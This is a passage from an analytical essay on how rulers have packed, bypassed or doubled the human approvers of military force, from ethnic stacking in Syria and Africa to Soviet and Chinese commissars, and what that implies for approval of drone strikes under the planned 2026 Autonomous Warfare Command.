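The opposite view is that a profession selects similar people, trains them alike and punishes those who deviate, so it hardly matters which of them decides. Some of the evidence supports this. Democratic and Republican police officers behaved much alike, and male and female judges differed consistently in only one of 13 areas of law. *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts*, which combined 84 studies, found that party explained only 38% of the variation in judges' ideology. The immigration judges who stayed may also have changed their decisions partly because the law changed.

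According to these findings, choosing people by broad category has a limited effect. But a ruler who packs an approval body can also pick individuals, such as a colonel who has never refused. The gap between two individuals can be far larger than the average gap between two groups, as it was in Miami.

How much approvers can use their own judgment also depends on the rule. Chicago officers differed most over suspicious behaviour and least over violent crime. By the same logic, a rule that forbids strikes on hospitals should leave less to the approver than one that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Senate committee's draft. Time pressure leaves even less room for judgment. If nearly every officer with only seconds to check a target accepts the computer's choice, a ruler who wants every strike approved won't need to choose compliant officers.

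## How have rulers filled the top of their armies with loyalists?

A ruler who wants approvers who never refuse has to predict how candidates will behave. Rulers who feared their own generals faced this problem long before automated weapons existed. Many gave the important military posts to members of their own ethnic group, which political scientists call *ethnic stacking*. It is a form of *coup-proofing*, which means making it harder for the armed forces to remove the ruler. Ethnicity is the best-studied criterion, but *Unpacking "Stacking"* (Allen and Brooks, 2023) points out that rulers also select by other identities and may combine several.

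### Promotion, shared fate and exclusion

Rulers usually start by giving loyalists the posts from which an officer could seize the capital or uncover a plot, such as command of the presidential guard and the intelligence services. Some stop there, while others go much further. Mobutu Sese Seko took power in 1965 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo and filled the officer corps with men from his native region. By the end of his rule about three decades later, they made up almost 80% of the corps, according to ADF Magazine's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020).

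Fear of what would follow the ruler's fall motivates officers from his group more than membership in the group, which doesn't make them loyal by itself. A successor from another group would probably take away their posts, and people the army had repressed might want revenge. So even an officer who despises the ruler has a reason to defend him, at least while the defence seems likely to succeed.

Officers the ruler passes over still command troops, and they can often see a purge coming. Kristen Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel* describes how such an officer brought down Milton Obote in Uganda. From 1966, Obote purged the army of Baganda soldiers, whose group had led the protests against him, and replaced them with fellow northerners. After two attempts on his life, he decided to restrict the officer corps further to his own Langi group and the allied Acholi. Idi Amin, an officer Obote had once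 favoured, expected to lose his place and seized power first, in 1971. Amin claimed that Obote had just agreed on a plan to disarm all troops except the Acholi and Langi, though Amin had an obvious interest in saying so. He then massacred soldiers from both groups and filled the army with his own supporters. He faced at least seven coup attempts before Tanzania overthrew him.

Excluded groups can also rebel from outside the army. Philip Roessler, whose work Harkness discusses, argues that rulers who expel their rivals accept a higher risk of civil war to lower the risk of a coup.

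### Syria's officers from 1970 to 2024

Hafez al-Assad took power in Syria in 1970, and his son Bashar succeeded him in 2000. The family belongs to the Alawite sect, which the Carnegie Endowment puts at about 10% of the population, compared with 70–75% for Sunnis. When the civil war began in 2011, most soldiers were Sunni, but Alawites held a disproportionate share of the senior posts, according to the Middle East Institute. *Brothers in Arms* (al-Mustafa, 2020) found that Alawites held all of the top 40 posts by 2020.

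No law required this, and the constitution banned sectarianism. Al-Mustafa traces the result to the people who controlled admission and promotion. Military Intelligence assessed every applicant to the military colleges and could keep out anyone it considered disloyal. The army's personnel office decided which officers were eligible for promotion, based on years of service and vacancies. But Branch 293, a unit of Military Intelligence that kept a secret file on each officer, effectively chose which of them to promote, subject to a commission headed by the president. Alawites had run both Military Intelligence and the branch since 1973. Because the regime controlled the choice among eligible officers, the eligibility rules themselves could look neutral.

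A few Sunnis reached senior ranks in the Syrian military. *Alawi Control of the Syrian Military Key to Regime's Survival*, written during the first protests, explains that this posed little risk to the Assads because senior Sunnis rarely commanded many troops directly, and only the Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime, could deploy inside Damascus. A Sunni general could therefore hold a high rank without being among those who approved the most important operations.

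In 2011 the Syrian regime sent the army against protesters, and up to 3,000 officers, mostly Sunnis, left that year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strength in Weakness* (2016) concludes that their departure did little damage because the formal structures they staffed were not essential. The regime overruled or bypassed officers who objected to the crackdown and sent orders through trusted men connected by family, sect and business. Thousands of people therefore objected at great personal risk, but they did not hold posts from which they could stop the crackdown.

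Sect and property both gave the officers who stayed something to lose if the regime fell, but property may have mattered more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assad's Officer Ghetto* (2015) emphasises property. It describes a military suburb of Damascus where officers, many from poor rural families, could buy homes they could never otherwise have afforded in the capital. When Hafez al-Assad died in 2000, many of them sent their families back to their villages until Bashar's succession was certain, which suggests they knew their homes depended on the Assads staying in power. By mid-2015 there was one recorded case of an officer leaving the suburb to join the opposition, and he had already retired. But officers needed connections to get a home there, so the residents were probably more loyal than average to begin with. Sect clearly mattered too, because the officers who left the army in 2011 were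 mostly Sunnis, although most officers were Alawites.

In late November 2024 a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked Aleppo. It took the city within two days and had overthrown Assad by December 8 (IISS, 2025). Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* follows one conscript, Farhan al-Khouli, who earned about $40 a month at an outpost near Idlib. The outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, because some had bribed their commanders to let them leave. When an officer phoned with an order to stand and fight, Khouli switched the phone to airplane mode, dropped his rifle and walked away. The air force's intelligence service threatened its men with punishment "without leniency" if they did not fight, but desertions increased.

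Stacking the Syrian army with loyalists was at most one cause of its collapse. Reuters' sources also blamed low pay, corruption and the departure of the Iranian and Hezbollah officers who had run much of the army's command. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, written during the offensive, found that senior Syrian commanders were absent from the Aleppo front, so each platoon or company had to decide whether to fight. Russia, whose air force had rescued Assad in 2015, was busy in Ukraine.

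An analyst quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought Assad had enough well-trained loyal troops to defend Damascus for a while, but they did not fight for the capital or, apparently, for the Alawite coast. A military intelligence officer told Reuters that resentment had spread to high-ranking Alawites. Still, rebels removed Assad, not his own generals. Stacking the army's top ranks with loyalists probably helped protect the family from its own officers for five decades, but it could not make hungry conscripts fight or persuade favoured officers to die for a ruler who was about to lose.

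### Tunisia and Egypt in 2011

The wave of protests that reached Syria had already removed two presidents. Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia on January 14, 2011, and Hosni Mubarak resigned in Egypt on February 11. The army eventually supported the president's removal in both countries, but Syria's army stayed with Assad. *Through the Lens of Strategic Studies* calls the difference puzzling because the three armies had similar cultures, structures and histories.

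Ben Ali had relied mainly on the police and kept the army small, poorly funded and away from politics. Risa Brooks argued in *Abandoned at the Palace* (2013) that this treatment helps explain why the army let him fall. Its officers had gained little from his rule and could expect to keep their careers under a successor. In a popular story, the army's chief, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire on protesters, but it is not clear that Ben Ali gave that order. Tunisia is therefore better evidence about whether officers will rescue a ruler than about whether a general can block an order to fire.

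Egypt's generals had more to protect, including factories, land and a large budget, but these belonged to the army, which could keep them after Mubarak left. A council of generals took over when he resigned in 2011. The army also removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, so it had probably acted in 2011 more out of its own interests than on a principle about how to treat protesters.

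Most officers in Tunisia and Egypt came from the same religious majority as the protesters, and neither president had convinced them that they would fall with him. But a comparison of three countries isn't enough to separate that explanation from others. Syria's protests, for example, turned into an armed conflict, which gave officers more reason to fear defeat. The Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad* says that their loyalty was entirely predictable, but it said so two years after the uprising began. In *Decisive Military Defections in Syria*, al Kattan (2016) recalls that observers spent years hoping they would defect.

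### How long did rulers who stacked stay in power?

A larger set of cases comes from Harkness (2022), in *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset*. It covers all African countries from independence to 2018 and includes 95.7% of their leaders. Harkness recorded which leaders stacked their security forces, on what identity, and how far down the ranks. The University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021) reports that 32.1% of leaders did so, and gives these averages:

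| How far the leader stacked the army | Mean time in power |
|---|---|
| Highest ranks only | 132.1 months |
| Whole officer corps | 111.1 months |
| Down to the rank and file | 97.0 months |
| No stacking | 71.5 months |

Leaders who put loyalists only at the top of their armies stayed in power almost twice as long as those who did not favor loyalists at all, and about three years longer than those who favored them all the way down the ranks. One explanation is that having loyalists at the top gives a ruler most of the protection, while favoring them in the lower ranks too makes more enemies.

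The comparison with leaders who did not stack is weak evidence for this, because Harkness found almost no stacking in consolidated democracies, where leaders leave when they lose elections or reach term limits. The 71.5-month figure therefore partly measures how often voters change governments.

Comparing the three groups of stackers avoids much of that problem but raises another, because secure rulers may have needed less stacking. A president with wide support could fill a few key posts and stop, while one who faced rebellion might recruit everyone he could trust. Allen (2019), in *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, found a similar pattern in Sudan under Omar al-Bashir, who filled the senior ranks with men from a few northern Arab tribes to protect against coups. His regime also recruited militias along ethnic lines, but to fight wars that the regular army was failing to win. If other rulers did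 the same, recruiting low-ranking soldiers by ethnicity was often a response to trouble that might have shortened their rule anyway.

Research by Jun Sudduth, which Harkness cites, finds that leaders at high risk of a coup often avoid coup-proofing because a purge might provoke the coup. The group that did not stack would then include some of the least secure rulers, making stacking look more protective than it was. Time in office is a less likely explanation for the order among the stackers. Rulers who last longer have more time to extend stacking to lower ranks, so those who stacked the most ranks should have served the longest, but they did not.

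The averages show that many rulers stayed in power for a long time without stacking the lower ranks, but they can't show that stacking only the top made rulers last longer. Stacking the top also did not always protect them. Bashir's own generals removed him in 2019 after months of protests.

An army filled with one ruler's loyalists can also endanger the next ruler. *The Ethnic Army and the State* (Harkness 2016) combines case studies with statistics on African armies and finds that leaders provoke coup attempts both when they build an ethnic army and when they dismantle a predecessor's. According to ADF Magazine's account of Harkness's research, the risk of a coup rises from under 20% to almost 90% when a country with an ethnic army elects a leader from a different ethnic group. Few African rulers with such armies have handed over power after losing an election, so the exact figures are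 less certain than the increase itself.

Diversifying an army by quota is also difficult. Al-Mustafa recommended regional quotas for Syria's military colleges, but Nigeria had tried quotas before its first coups in 1966. *Today they are going to kill us*, a study of the Nigerian army from 1957 to 1966, found that the quotas lowered professional standards and caused resentment among rival groups.

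### The price in competence

A ruler who promotes for loyalty chooses from fewer candidates and may have to accept worse ones. A conscript who served in a Syrian mapping unit in 2002 told Carnegie Endowment researchers that he had to do basic tasks for his colonel, who lacked elementary map-making skills. The colonel had relatives in the security services, became a brigadier general in 2005 and later commanded a brigade in the civil war.

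In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a mathematical model in which a ruler may prefer a less competent subordinate. In a simplified version, a plotter asks the security minister to join a coup. One plotter in four is strong enough to win with the minister's help. The rest will fail, and the ruler will execute anyone who joined them. A mediocre minister can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so joining means a 75% chance of death, and he stays loyal. A shrewd minister can tell, and joins only the strong ones. The ruler therefore loses power in a quarter of these plots if the minister is shrewd, and in none if he is mediocre.

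A ruler who faces few serious plots can risk appointing a shrewd minister and benefit from his skill. In the model, it is mainly weak and vulnerable dictators who give up competence, which fits the suspicion that insecurity explains part of Harkness's pattern. Egorov and Sonin also note that a dictator can punish traitors only if he survives. That may be why the intelligence service's threats achieved so little in December 2024, when Syrian soldiers could see that Assad might soon be gone.

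In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how guarding against coups affects an army in battle, comparing North with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran. Rulers who fear coups tend to promote officers for loyalty, restrict large exercises, keep decisions at the top and stop officers from talking to each other, and each of these practices makes an army fight worse. Iraq is a useful test because the practices changed while Saddam Hussein stayed in power. His army performed poorly for much of its war with Iran. After losing the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let selected units train realistically and promote on merit, and in April 1988 they retook the peninsula in about two days. By then Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons, so better officers were only part of the reason, but the change probably helped. It suggests that even a suspicious ruler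 will accept the risk of a competent army when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger.

### What might carry over to a small approval loop

None of these studies concerns automated force, so applying them to the people who approve its use is an inference. Three differences would make an approval loop easier to fill with loyalists than an army, though each has limits.

A ruler whose drones did most of the fighting would have fewer posts to fill, because he would depend mainly on approvers and technicians. The Assads controlled the top 40 posts, but they still needed tens of thousands of soldiers who had little reason to fight for them. Khouli refused by switching off his phone and leaving, which would work less well against drones. It would stop a strike only if the approver was "in the loop", meaning the strike needed approval, and not if the approver was "on the loop", meaning the strike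 would go ahead unless vetoed.

Software might also let rulers choose loyal officers without giving up as much military effectiveness. If it identifies targets and plans strikes, a colonel who can't read a map may be able to run an effective campaign. The software would help less where approval takes real judgment, because a poor officer might not notice that it had targeted an ambulance. It might also make loyalists more of a threat to the ruler. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a shrewd minister is dangerous because he can tell when a plot will succeed, and software could give a mediocre loyalist the same information.

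Finally, approvers whom the ruler pushes out would have less power to resist than army officers. Obote's plans threatened Amin, who commanded soldiers, and fear of such officers may have stopped other rulers from attempting a purge. An approver at a console usually commands no troops and can only resign, sue or talk to a journalist, as some of the dismissed immigration judges did. A ruler has much less to fear from that than from a mutiny. But an approver who also holds a field command or can disable the weapons could still strike first, as Amin did.

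## What happens when a ruler builds a second force with its own approvers?

Replacing officers with loyalists is slow and can provoke those who expect to lose their posts. A ruler can instead leave the officers in place and build another force that doesn't need their consent. Suppose the colonel who doubted that the truck driver was a fighter refuses the strike again. The ruler's staff send the footage to an interior ministry unit with its own armed drones, and the commander there approves the strike, which kills the driver. The colonel still has the job and the veto, and a human approved the strike, as the rule requires.

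A bypass like this is harder to notice than packing because nobody loses a post. A law requiring the government to report every dismissal would not reveal it. But the ruler needs a second force that can carry out the strike. If only the army has drones that can reach the truck or the phone records that locate it, the colonel's refusal still stops the strike.

### Three guards outside the army

Rulers have usually built second forces to protect themselves from their armies. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*, which means keeping armed forces that can oppose the regular military and are outside its command.

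Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard in Iraq is a standard example. *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2021) describes it as a force outside military command, stationed near the capital. It answered to Saddam, not to the defence minister, and in its last years his younger son Qusay supervised it. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, retreating soldiers helped start a revolt in Basra that spread across the south. Saddam could not rely on an army whose men had joined the rebels, but the Republican Guard crushed the revolt. He did not fully trust the Guard either, and gave the job of protecting Baghdad to a separate Special Republican Guard.

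The Saudi National Guard recruits heavily from tribes with old ties to the royal family. It has had its own ministry since 2013 and answers to the king, while the army answers to the defence ministry. For decades, different princes ran the two forces. Prince Abdullah led the Guard from the early 1960s, became king in 2005 and later handed the Guard to his son Mutaib. In November 2017, King Salman dismissed Mutaib, and the authorities detained him the same day. Salman's son, Crown Prince Mohammed, was already defence minister. The two forces remained separate, but rival branches of the family no longer ran them.

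Vladimir Putin created Russia's National Guard in April 2016, mainly from the interior ministry's troops and riot police. Its director, Viktor Zolotov, used to run Putin's bodyguard and reports directly to him. Before 2016, an order to those troops went through the interior minister, so the change removed one official who might have objected. But when the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June 2023 and sent a column towards Moscow, the National Guard did not stop it. The column turned back after Wagner's leader made a deal.

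### Why coups fail more often against divided forces

The largest study of whether counterbalancing works is Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). De Bruin says in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced.

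There are two main explanations for why a second force hinders coups. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate with forces whose commanders they rarely meet, or members of the second force may resist because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, to see which explanation fitted better. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than coordination problems. If so, members of the second force may resist a coup even if they dislike the ruler, as long as they fear the successor more.

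Four of these 16 coup attempts succeeded, compared with nearly half of all attempts. De Bruin chose the cases to study how coups unfold, so the gap doesn't measure how much counterbalancing helps. The book's statistical results are better evidence that it helps.

Gabon's recent history shows that a second force can protect a ruler but can also overthrow him. In January 2019, gendarmes stopped a group of soldiers who were trying to overthrow President Ali Bongo. In August 2023, the commander of Bongo's Republican Guard removed him. Burkina Faso's presidential guard also attempted a coup in 2015.

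Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, reports that she found counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard and then asked parliament to approve a popular militia. The militia's official purpose was to help Rhodesia gain independence, but De Bruin described it as "separate from the army and designed as a counter to it" in Page 99 Test (2020), a blog that asks authors about a single page of their books. Officers took the plans as a sign that Nkrumah wanted to replace them, and they overthrew him in February 1966.

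The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin found more coup attempts after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but no statistically significant increase after they created presidential guards or militarised police. She acknowledges that her data can't rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a ruler might still accept the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 5% chance of being overthrown. Suppose also that a second force halves the success rate but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The ruler's risk that year is 20% × 25%, which is still 5%, and it falls to 2.5% a year once the army has accepted the new force. But if officers strike before the force is ready to fight, as may be roughly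 what happened to Nkrumah, the first-year risk is 20% × 50%, or 10%.

Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works, partly because they count different forces. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that counterbalancing is effective. Yet Jin reports in *Coup-proofing* that Powell found no significant link between the number of ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their success, but did find fewer attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces were present. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

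A coup attempt that meets armed resistance is more likely to become a civil war. The Strategy Bridge gives De Bruin's example of the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless and another in 1965 led to civil war.

### Do divided forces keep firing on protesters?

For an approval loop, whether divided forces obey the ruler's order to put down an uprising matters at least as much as whether they use force without orders, as in a coup. Earlier studies by Marianne Dahl and Philipp Lutscher found that forces divided to prevent coups were more likely to defect, meaning that some units joined the opposition. Lutscher found that the risk was lowest at a moderate level of division.

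*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) argued that the result depends on why a government divides its forces. India faces little risk of a coup, and it has many separate forces because fighting insurgents takes different training and equipment from deterring Pakistan. Coup-proofing tends to leave soldiers resentful and badly prepared, and they may change sides because they expect to lose.

To test this, Dworschak used data on 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries from 1981 to 2006. No data set records rulers' motives, so he used a country's underlying coup risk as a proxy. Where that risk was very low, moving from a single force to moderate division cut the predicted chance of a defection in a given year from 76% to 14%. Where it was high, division probably increased defections, though the evidence was weaker.

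The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Defections occurred in only 22% of the years with data, so the 76% describes an unusual case. The effect also shrank somewhat when Dworschak left out India. The study counts only units that openly joined the opposition, so it would not include an officer who quietly declined to fire and stayed in the barracks.

Still, the findings suggest that a ruler can end up with forces that keep firing even if he doesn't fear a coup. Tunisia under Habib Bourguiba, who ruled before Ben Ali, had a well-funded army and separate interior ministry forces trained to handle unrest. The army resented helping suppress the uprisings of 1978 and 1984, but Dworschak reports no insubordination. Professional, specialised forces may be less likely than neglected ones to refuse a ruler's orders.

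### Who can stop the ruler, and who can remove the ruler

Separate armed forces can restrain each other, as the Gabonese gendarmes did in 2019, which is an argument for keeping them separate. But the same division that protects a ruler from coups can also make it easier to carry out a crackdown. Plotters need every strong force near the capital to join them or stand aside, so each has something close to a veto over removing the ruler. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd, however, may need only one willing force.

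A second commander then gives the ruler another chance to get approval, just as the day-shift colonel gave the staff another chance after the night shift refused. A ruler who can pick that commander has an even better chance.

In the past, the small size of these second forces has limited this kind of bypass. A presidential guard can clear one square, but putting down a nationwide revolt may also require the army, and then the army's refusal matters. Armed drones could weaken that limit if they let a small force do work that used to require a large one.

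Under President Barack Obama, the CIA and the US military each carried out drone strikes in Yemen, with separate chains of command and separate target lists. In 2013, Obama issued guidance that set common standards for strikes outside active war zones, whichever organisation carried them out. Such a rule is harder to bypass by switching forces because it applies to the strike itself. But a later president could withdraw the guidance, and Donald Trump replaced it in 2017.

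### The American reorganisation of 2026

The Pentagon spent much of 2026 moving its drone programmes out of their separate offices. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new combatant command for robotic warfare in its version of the defence policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several armed services, and a four-star general would lead this one if the bill became law.

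*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo around the start of July creating a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems. "Direct reporting" means that the manager answers to the department's leaders without going through one of the armed services. Portfolio managers develop and buy weapons, so this one has influence over what the drones can do, but the post carries no authority to approve strikes.

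On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each armed service would also set up its own command to supply it.

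Hegseth gave military reasons for the new command. He said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly, and he wanted to combine buying drones with using them, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the aim as fixing a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. These reasons are plausible, since the armed services have struggled to buy and deploy cheap drones in large numbers, and senators had proposed a similar command more than three months earlier.

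The new command would not be a counterweight in De Bruin's sense. She told Hamilton College in 2020 that such forces must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command, but this one would be part of that chain. She has also said that her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. Her results therefore give no reason to expect that Hegseth's creation of a command would lead to a coup attempt. Dworschak's idea of dividing forces so that they can specialise fits the plan better.

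Whether the new command would create a bypass, though, depends on who would approve its operations, not on why it was created. Those approvers are undecided. Hegseth has promised a four-star commander, and a November 30 Pentagon memo set a deadline of January 7, 2027 for sending Trump the department's choice. In Vincent's account of the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces and "deliver persistent combat power". That could mean supplying drones to other commanders or using drones in combat itself.

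The Autonomous Warfare Command could resemble either of two existing commands. Special Operations Command mainly trains and equips its troops, who usually fight under the commander responsible for the region. If the new command worked that way, regional commanders and their subordinates would go on approving strikes. Cyber Command carries out operations itself. If the new command did the same, a president whose regional commander objected to a drone strike could assign the strike to a second commander with separate staff and operators.

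Building a second force would extend a power presidents already have. They nominate all commanders, and they can dismiss one who objects to a mission or give the mission to another. But the new commander often has to rely on the same pilots, intelligence staff and bases as the old one, and some of those people may share the objection. A command with its own drones and operators would need less help from them.

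The command could also affect who becomes an approver even if it never runs an operation. Hegseth is introducing career paths for autonomous warfare specialists within each service. If officers in a small new field depend on a few superiors for promotion, those superiors will strongly influence who eventually sits at the consoles. Leaving promotions with the separate services would spread that influence.

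For now, two Hegseth appointees who report directly to him are designing the command. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, is the project's chief executive, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, is its chief operating officer. They were due to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and aim to have it operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires legislation, which would let Congress specify who approves the command's strikes. But according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then set up much of the organisation and decide who approves what before Congress votes on either.

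## What does a political officer's signature add?

A ruler who distrusts the army can also leave it whole and put a second person beside each commander. Communist governments did this with the *political commissar*, an officer the ruling party places in a military unit with authority alongside the commander. Where an order needs the commissar's signature to take effect, the commissar is an approver, which on paper doubles the number of people who can stop the order.

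### The Red Army's second signature

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 and soon faced a civil war with few experienced officers of their own. *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981) reports that most unit commanders in their new Red Army had served the tsar. The party did not trust these men. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, needed their skills but feared they would turn their troops against the government.

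Trotsky's solution, set out in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918), was for commissars to receive the same reports as the commanders and countersign their orders. An order from a military council was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it.

The signature certified only that the commander had military reasons for the order and was not plotting against the government. A commissar who merely thought an attack was foolish had to let it go ahead and report his objection to a higher council. He could block an order only if he had grounds to believe its motive was counterrevolutionary. Once he had signed, he had to make sure the troops obeyed, and he faced immediate dismissal and prosecution if he connived at disobedience.

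Like the second key in a Minuteman launch centre, the commissar's signature makes unauthorised use less likely. But it can also make officers less likely to refuse an authorised order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ruler orders the unit to fire on a crowd. A commander alone would refuse 20% of the time. The commissar would refuse 2% of the time, and would persuade or frighten half of the reluctant commanders into obeying. The chance that the order is blocked falls from 20% to about 12%, even though two people must sign.

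### On and off from 1925 to 1942

Soviet leaders repeatedly dropped the second signature and brought it back. In 1925 Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began replacing it with single command, unit by unit, wherever the party considered the commander reliable. By then, more than 75% of corps commanders were party members. Connolly writes that single command covered every unit by 1931.

Joseph Stalin restored the commissars in May 1937, as his purge of the officer corps was beginning. Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, found that Western historians generally connect the two events. The official Soviet explanation was that the army had more equipment and its soldiers had growing cultural and political needs. Under the new rules, the commissar and the commander both signed all of a unit's orders. They also jointly assessed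 the unit's officers and proposed whom to promote or remove, so the commissar now influenced who the other approvers would be.

Stalin then purged the commissars, evidently not trusting the people he had sent to watch his commanders. According to figures that Bruz takes from Western historians, the victims included all 17 army commissars, 25 of 28 corps commissars and 34 of 36 brigade commissars.

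In August 1940 the government returned to single command, on the grounds that the commissars had done their main job. Germany invaded the following June, and within four weeks the government had reinstated them. The July 1941 order, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), told them to exercise "rigid control over the fulfillment of all orders issued by the high command".

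The Soviet government abolished military commissars for the last time on October 9, 1942. The decree, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), openly attributes the system to distrust of the tsar's former officers. It adds that commanders had since proved their devotion in battle, and that keeping commissars could make the troops harder to command. Governments tend to flatter their officers during a war, but TIME's *World Battlefronts* also took the change as a sign that Stalin trusted their loyalty. Political officers stayed on as commanders' deputies, but orders no longer required their signature. The political officer on the submarine B-59 was a deputy of this kind.

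Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* describes the same pattern throughout Soviet history, with political officers gaining power when the Kremlin was most nervous about the army. Trotsky's order and the decrees of 1940 to 1942 gave these officers no role in protecting anyone from the government's own orders.

### How an order would pass through the Chinese army

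China's army still has political commissars and still answers to the Communist Party. The Communist forces assigned the first commissars in 1929, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*. A commissar has the same grade as the commander and can co-sign orders, as the China scholar Li Nan explains.

Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, describes a party standing committee in each regiment or larger unit that decides major questions, so the commander and commissar do not decide them alone. The committee consists of five or six leading officers, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The commissar also tells the commander's superior how well the commander is performing.

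The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, is at the top. China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, so he does not need to win a vote, and the other members are closer to advisers than approvers.

Suppose the commission orders armed drones over a city where people are protesting. The order would go to the theatre command for that region, then to a group army (a force of tens of thousands of soldiers) and then to a brigade. At each level the commander and commissar would receive it, and the standing committee would decide how to carry it out, including which battalion flies. A brigade commissar who refused to co-sign would be defying the party he is there to represent. If the flight were the brigade commander's own idea, the commissar could refuse with little risk, and his superiors would probably praise him.

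In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. Lim acknowledges that the definition of an emergency may be too vague. A commander whose drones have seconds to strike a target could call almost any decision an emergency, so the second signature would no longer restrain even the commander.

Some scholars doubt that commissars are really the commander's equals, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees. Command and political careers also overlap. Lim cites an analysis that found five air force commissars who had earlier held senior commands and three who later commanded the air force. Officers with similar backgrounds are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

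### General Xu says no

The best-documented refusal in the Chinese system dates from 1989. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks when Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission, decided on May 17 to impose martial law. The next day Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, left the hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone to receive his orders.

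A six-hour recording of Xu's secret 1990 court-martial surfaced in late 2025. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) provides an English record. Liu Zhenhua, the political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, and other leaders told Xu to send 15,000 soldiers to the capital by May 20, with weapons and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles.

Xu replied that this was a mass political movement and called for a political solution. He said that if force was necessary, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs. He also said that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds, and that carrying out the task might make someone "a sinner of history". He suggested that party and government leaders discuss the decision properly, and said the legislature could discuss it too. When his superiors insisted that the order go through him,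 he said they could appoint him and could also dismiss him. One general testified that the room went silent for about a minute, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

Under pressure from Liu, Xu then telephoned the order to his own army's commissar, Wang Fuyi. Wang testified that Xu said he could not command and left the others to decide who would. The 38th now had its order and a second leader, equal in rank to Xu, who could act on it. That night the region's leaders asked Wang to change Xu's mind, and Wang's deputy also went to the hospital to try. Every commissar who appears in the trial record either passed the order on or pressed Xu to obey it.

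Xu gave in the next day and agreed to lead his troops. But *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission, had decided the night before to strip him of command. On June 3 and 4, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in Beijing, or thousands by some estimates. The 38th, under a new commander, became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Xu went to prison for five years. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets, and he died in 2021.

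The recording shows that Xu's refusal was more limited than in the legend, which says he stopped his army. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to take part. The recording also shows that he received the order orally and was summoned without other army commanders. Wu Renhua, a historian who joined the protests, told The New York Times that this may have been meant to keep generals from sharing their doubts.

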